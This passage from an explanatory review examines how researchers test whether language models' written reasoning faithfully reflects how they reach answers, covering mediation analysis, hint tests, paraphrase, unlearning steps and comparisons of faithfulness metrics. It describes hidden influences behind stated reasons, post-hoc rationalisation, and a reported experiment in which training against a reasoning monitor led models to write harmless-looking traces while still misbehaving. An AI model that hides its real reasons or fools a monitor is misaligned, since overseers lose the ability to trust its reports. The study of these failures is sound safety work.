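Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems in which each operation uses earlier results. To edit a problem, they replaced one operation with a fixed value, much as if the cafeteria question stated that 5 apples were left after lunch. A program worked out the new correct answer, and the model's response counted as appropriate if it gave that answer. These are the counts for 1,000 problems with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI:

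| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response to the edit | 299 | 208 | 507 |
| Any other response | 216 | 277 | 493 |
| Total | 515 | 485 | 1,000 |

The rate was 58.1% among the correct items and 50.7% overall, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points. The two smallest gaps were not statistically significant, though those runs had only 100 and 200 problems.

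Difficulty probably explains part of the gap, since a model is more likely to solve both versions of an easy problem. When a problem had one editable operation, GLM-5.3 got the original right 75% of the time and the edited version 92% of the time. With eight, the figures were 36% and 42%. Pan and Pan split the covariance into a part between groups of problems with different numbers of editable operations and a part within each group. The differences between groups account for 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 points, and the other 4.2 points are unexplained.

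The number of operations is a rough measure of difficulty, so better measures might explain more. Problems with eleven operations had a higher rate of appropriate responses than those with three to eight. The model may also have used shortcuts. The problems contained a cue that usually stated the correct answer, and the edits left the cue unchanged. Pan and Pan found no sign that the model had copied the cue, but their check would not detect silent copying when the cue was correct.

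This experiment also differs from the tests it is meant to inform. Pan and Pan edited the problem, not the model's written reasoning, and had the model solve it afresh. Responding appropriately therefore means solving a second, similar problem, and success on that is probably related to success on the first. The formula applies to any test, but the gap could be much larger or smaller when researchers edit the model's own reasoning.

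Restricting a test to correct answers also distorts the balance between the four cells of the first table. A model that relies on flawed reasoning usually gets the answer wrong, so the restriction removes most of those cases but keeps cases in which the model wrote flawed reasoning, ignored it and got the answer right. Pan and Pan calculate a hypothetical example in which the restriction reverses the ranking of two models. The first relies on its reasoning 45% of the time and the second 70%, but among correct answers the figures are 50.4% and 30.8%, because the second model's reasoning almost never succeeds without a shortcut. They recommend testing every item whenever the right response to each edit is known. When it isn't known, as is often the case in ordinary prose, they ask researchers to state which items they left out.

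## What can a mediation measure fail to show?

Written reasoning may be a poor account of how the model reached its answer even if a mediation study finds that the question affects the answer only through that reasoning. This is possible even when the study scores every item and uses replacement text that the model might have written itself. Jacovi and Goldberg used "faithfulness" to mean the accuracy of the account, and an accurate account can have no effect on the answer. According to a 2024 argument, dependence on the text alone is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

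### An accurate account with no effect

A single internal process can produce both an accurate account and the answer, without the account influencing the answer. Imagine asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model recalls that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, writes down both facts and answers "Austin". If the question names Oakland, it recalls California and Sacramento in the same way. Now suppose that when the model answers, it recalls the facts again from the question and barely uses what it wrote. The probability of "Sacramento" might be:

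| | Dallas reasoning | Oakland reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas question | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Oakland question | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The natural direct effect (NDE) is 0.94 and the natural indirect effect (NIE) is 0.02, so the reasoning mediates about 2% of the total effect of 0.96. By this measure the reasoning is almost entirely unfaithful, but a reader who believed the reasoning would be right about how the model found the capital. Such cases are probably common on easy questions, like the one about Paris in the forced-speech thought experiment.

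### A decisive text that misleads

The text can also control the answer through something other than its ordinary meaning. Suppose a model decides on loans, and two applications differ only in the applicant's postcode. In both cases the reasoning discusses income and debts in the same way. But for the first postcode it opens with "Let's look at", for the second it opens with "Let us consider", and the model's decision depends on the opening. The probability of rejection might be:

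| | "Let's look at" | "Let us consider" |
|---|---|---|
| First postcode | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Second postcode | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Here the NDE is 0 and the NIE is 0.75, so the mediated share is 100%. The reasoning gets a perfect score, even though it gives income and debts as the basis for a decision that rested on the postcode.

Reasoning text can be misleading even without steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text). For example, a model might choose whichever option its reasoning mentions most often. The text would then determine the answer, but the argument in it would be irrelevant.

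### Words or considerations?

"Reasoning" in the causal graph can mean either the string of text in front of the model or the considerations that the text expresses, a distinction made in a later clarification of the 2024 argument.

For example, Turpin and colleagues asked a model in a 2023 study whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. It is, because "the eighteen" refers to a line on a soccer pitch. When the user suggested that the sentence was implausible, the model argued that the phrase is not common in soccer and did not mention the suggestion.

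The suggestion may have worked entirely through the text of the reasoning, yet it bypassed the considerations given there, because the user's opinion is not among them. Whether it bypassed the "reasoning" depends on which of the two the word means. Much of the disagreement between hint tests and mediation studies is therefore about which variable to measure.

| Experiment | What it tests |
|---|---|
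| Truncation, filler, inserted mistakes, or reasoning from another question | Whether the answer depends on the text |
| Hint tests | Whether a known influence appears among the considerations |
| Paraphrase | Whether the wording matters beyond the considerations it expresses |
| Predicting behaviour from the reasoning | Whether the model acts as the stated considerations imply |

The order of the text determines the direction of the causal arrows only on the first reading. On the second reading, the model's early leaning towards an answer can influence which considerations it writes, so an arrow can run from the answer to the reasoning.

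### What the score leaves out

A mediation score doesn't show why the model wrote the reasoning it did. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang et al., 2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer. One model might reject the Rooney sentence to please the user, and another because the suggestion made it doubt what it knew about soccer. If both write the same argument and follow it equally closely, their mediation tables will have the same values in all four cells. The two models might still behave very differently with a user who admits to knowing nothing about soccer.

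The score also doesn't show whether the reasoning left out an important influence. Jia and colleagues call reasoning complete if the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known. They write this as I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where P is the prompt, A the answer and C the reasoning. The loan reasoning meets this condition because its opening words already determine the probability of rejection. For Barez and colleagues, complete reasoning must disclose all the relevant causes, which the loan reasoning does not do.

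A mediation analysis measures each effect as a difference between two questions, so it misses any influence that applies equally to both. If training had taught a model to favour one bank's products, the model might recommend them in all four cells, and the analysis would find no effect.

Zaman and Srivastava regard many such omissions as incompleteness, and suggest that reasoning is detailed enough in practice if an observer can use it to reproduce the model's answer. Barez and colleagues also accept that a useful account need not match the internal computation one to one. This seems right, but reproducing the answer is a weak standard for a supervisor. Someone who reads that an applicant has a low income and large debts can predict a rejection without learning that the applicant's postcode affected the decision.

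A single score for a whole trace also does not show which steps mattered. An NIE of 0.5 for a trace of twenty sentences might come from an error in the fourth sentence, from small effects of many sentences, or from a last line that states the answer. Researchers can test each step separately, but the results need not add up to the effect of the whole trace, because steps can duplicate one another or work only in combination. Basu and Chakraborty describe a study in which corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer after 70% to 85% of the trace, which a whole-trace score would not show.

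### When one pass is not enough

The Dallas example works only because the model can answer without writing anything. It can't do that on a sufficiently long task, because a single pass can do only so much. Korbak and colleagues explained that to go further, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in. Later positions in the text can also read what earlier positions computed, but only from lower layers, so this doesn't lengthen the chain of computation.

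Suppose one pass can complete at most 8 dependent steps and a task has 40. The model needs at least five passes in sequence, so it must hand over intermediate results through the text at least four times. In general, a task of n dependent steps needs at least ⌈n ÷ k⌉ − 1 handovers if each pass can complete at most k steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each token in the text can also carry only a little information, at most 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers.

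A fixed row of dots can't carry intermediate results from one forward pass to the next, because it is the same whatever the model has computed. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which filler tokens did help models, particularly after special training. Those tokens give the model more room to compute in parallel.

This is a strong reply to the first counterexample, but it doesn't rule out the second, in which the model encodes its intermediate results in a way that readers don't understand. According to the 2024 argument, this is unlikely by default because models are already good at reasoning in human language and would gain little from a code unless training discouraged them from revealing their real reasons. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which training created this pressure. The reward depended partly on a monitor's reading of the reasoning, and the models learned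 to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

Paraphrasing tests directly for hidden content. Rewording both loan traces so that neither keeps its opening phrase removes the difference in rejection rates, and the NIE falls from 0.75 to 0. If the NIE had stayed at 0.75, the cause would have to be something the rewording preserved, such as the order or choice of facts. The 2023 paraphrase test showed no sign of hidden content, though it could have missed a code that affected only a few answers.

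### Removing the knowledge behind a step

When an experimenter deletes a sentence from the reasoning, the model may still know what the sentence said. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model and leave the text alone. They call dependence on the text "contextual" faithfulness. Agreement between the text and what the model has stored in its weights, or parameters, is "parametric" faithfulness. Their test has three stages:

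1. The model writes its reasoning, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. They take one sentence at a time and train a copy of the model to make that sentence less probable. They update only one group of weights, in layers that seem to store facts.
3. They ask the altered copy the original question without letting it write any reasoning, and compare its answer with the original model's direct answer.

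Under the hard score, a trace is faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. The soft score measures how much unlearning each sentence lowers the probability of the original answer. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the sentence scores 0.55.

The researchers use controls to check that the sentence has become less probable, that the altered model still answers 20 other questions from the dataset the same way, and that its general knowledge is intact. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, the probability of the unlearned sentence fell by an average of 43%, 98.3% of the control answers stayed the same, and a general test score fell from 63.9 to 63.8.

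In the Dallas example, unlearning "Dallas is in Texas" should change the model's answer, so the reasoning would correctly count as faithful under this test even though its mediated share is only 2%.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The training may have failed to remove the relevant knowledge, the model may have had another route to the answer, or the reasoning may have been false. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound, provided that each changed answer came from a valid intervention. That condition is demanding for the hard score. If unlearning a sentence changes an unrelated answer 1.7% of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 16% chance of producing at least one such change, so a long trace could pass by luck.

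The test also has the opposite limitation to mediation. It can't examine long calculations, where the text is most likely to matter, because the altered model has to answer without writing. The method therefore suits only questions the model can answer directly, and Zaman and Srivastava applied it only where a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

### Predicting behaviour from the reasoning

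Another approach is to check whether the reasoning correctly predicts what the model does on other inputs. *Position* (2026) describes a version in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies. The loan reasoning implies that a higher income could change the decision and that a new postcode would not. Changing the postcode raises the probability of rejection from 0.10 to 0.85, which shows that the reasoning gives a false account of the decision. But researchers have to think of changing the postcode, and they could easily test only the factors mentioned in the reasoning.

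Two different processes can also produce the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal activity combined remembered approximate sums with other addition features. When asked how it had done the sum, the model said it had added digit by digit and carried the one. Both methods give 95, so an observer who believed the model's description would predict its answers correctly, at least until it made a mistake.

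### Combining the tests

Since each method misses something, Barez and colleagues recommend several kinds of causal check. Researchers can edit the text, train a second model to distinguish reasoning that the first model used from plausible decoys, or patch the first model's activations. Zaman and Srivastava recommend that studies using hint tests also report mediation analysis and the results of corrupting the text.

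Zaman and Srivastava's results show that whether a trace counts as faithful can depend on the test. They took traces that had failed the hint test and tried two other tests on them. With the black-squares hint, up to 60% of Llama-3.2-3B's traces passed the filler test, meaning the answer changed when three dots replaced the reasoning. At least half of that model's eligible traces passed the unlearning test in every setting. Gemma-3-4B showed the opposite pattern, doing better on the filler test than on unlearning. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single measure captures faithfulness. That may be true, but the tests would also disagree if some were unreliable.

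### Testing the tests

All these measures are proxies for faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues stress in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. One way to check a proxy is to build cases where the true reason is known.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, which preceded their work on hints, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they made one version of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. A good measure should score that explanation higher for the first model than for the second, which random scoring would do half the time.

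None of the seven measures beat chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, with results significantly better than chance in five of eight cases. The filler test scored the true explanation higher 82% of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B on simple facts, but only 28% of the time for Gemma-2-9B. On questions requiring several steps of reasoning, no measure was significantly better than chance.

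These results are discouraging, but the study has weaknesses. In the main experiments, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by putting new facts in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves. A model should usually assign a higher probability to a faithful explanation than to an unfaithful one, but on the analogy task this happened less than half the time, so the "known" reasons there may have been wrong. The scoring also counted ties as failures, which penalises yes-or-no measures. In one case, the yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008, while the graded version scored 0.824.

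Shen and colleagues' *FaithCoT-Bench* compares measures with human judgement. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models, looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps. About 58% of the unfaithful traces got that label because of breaks in the connection between the question, the steps and the answer, so the labels partly measure whether the reasoning is sound.

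*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* used these labels to test a step-removal score, which is the average change in the answer's probability when an experimenter removes one step at a time:

score = (1 ÷ T) × the sum over all T steps of |P(answer | full reasoning) − P(answer | reasoning without that step)|

A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. But in randomly chosen pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the faithful trace scored higher only 34.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among correct answers, faithful traces averaged 0.230 and post-hoc traces averaged 0.405.

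The proposed explanation is close to the Dallas example. A model that can solve a problem works out the answer again when a step is missing, so its honest reasoning gets a low score. It may depend much more on a made-up argument for an answer it would not otherwise give. The score measures how much the answer depends on the text, and in these traces strong dependence was often a sign of rationalisation.

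A second test didn't depend on the experts' judgement. It used traces in which a hint had moved the model from a wrong answer to the hinted one without appearing in the reasoning. The score again pointed the wrong way, at 38.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. However, the comparison traces came from problems the model had solved without a hint, so the model was bound to be better at recovering their missing steps. By the study's own account, the result confirms the explanation more than it provides independent evidence against the score.

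GPT-4o-mini did better than the step-removal score when prompted to read each trace without seeing the correct answer, ranking 78.2% of pairs correctly. Its success rate was 83.0% among traces with correct answers but 67.9% among those with wrong answers, which included most of the traces the experts had called unfaithful.

A separate 2026 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that some text-editing measures did worse than chance. According to Pan and Pan, the study's ground truth came from questions that models could answer correctly without reasoning and from responses that followed a wrong hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such "ground truth" remains tied to particular tasks and constructions. Neither *A Causal Lens* nor *Two Regimes* tested the natural direct and indirect effects. But a low indirect effect is ambiguous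 in the same way as a low step-removal score, because a model that can work out the answer again will produce both.
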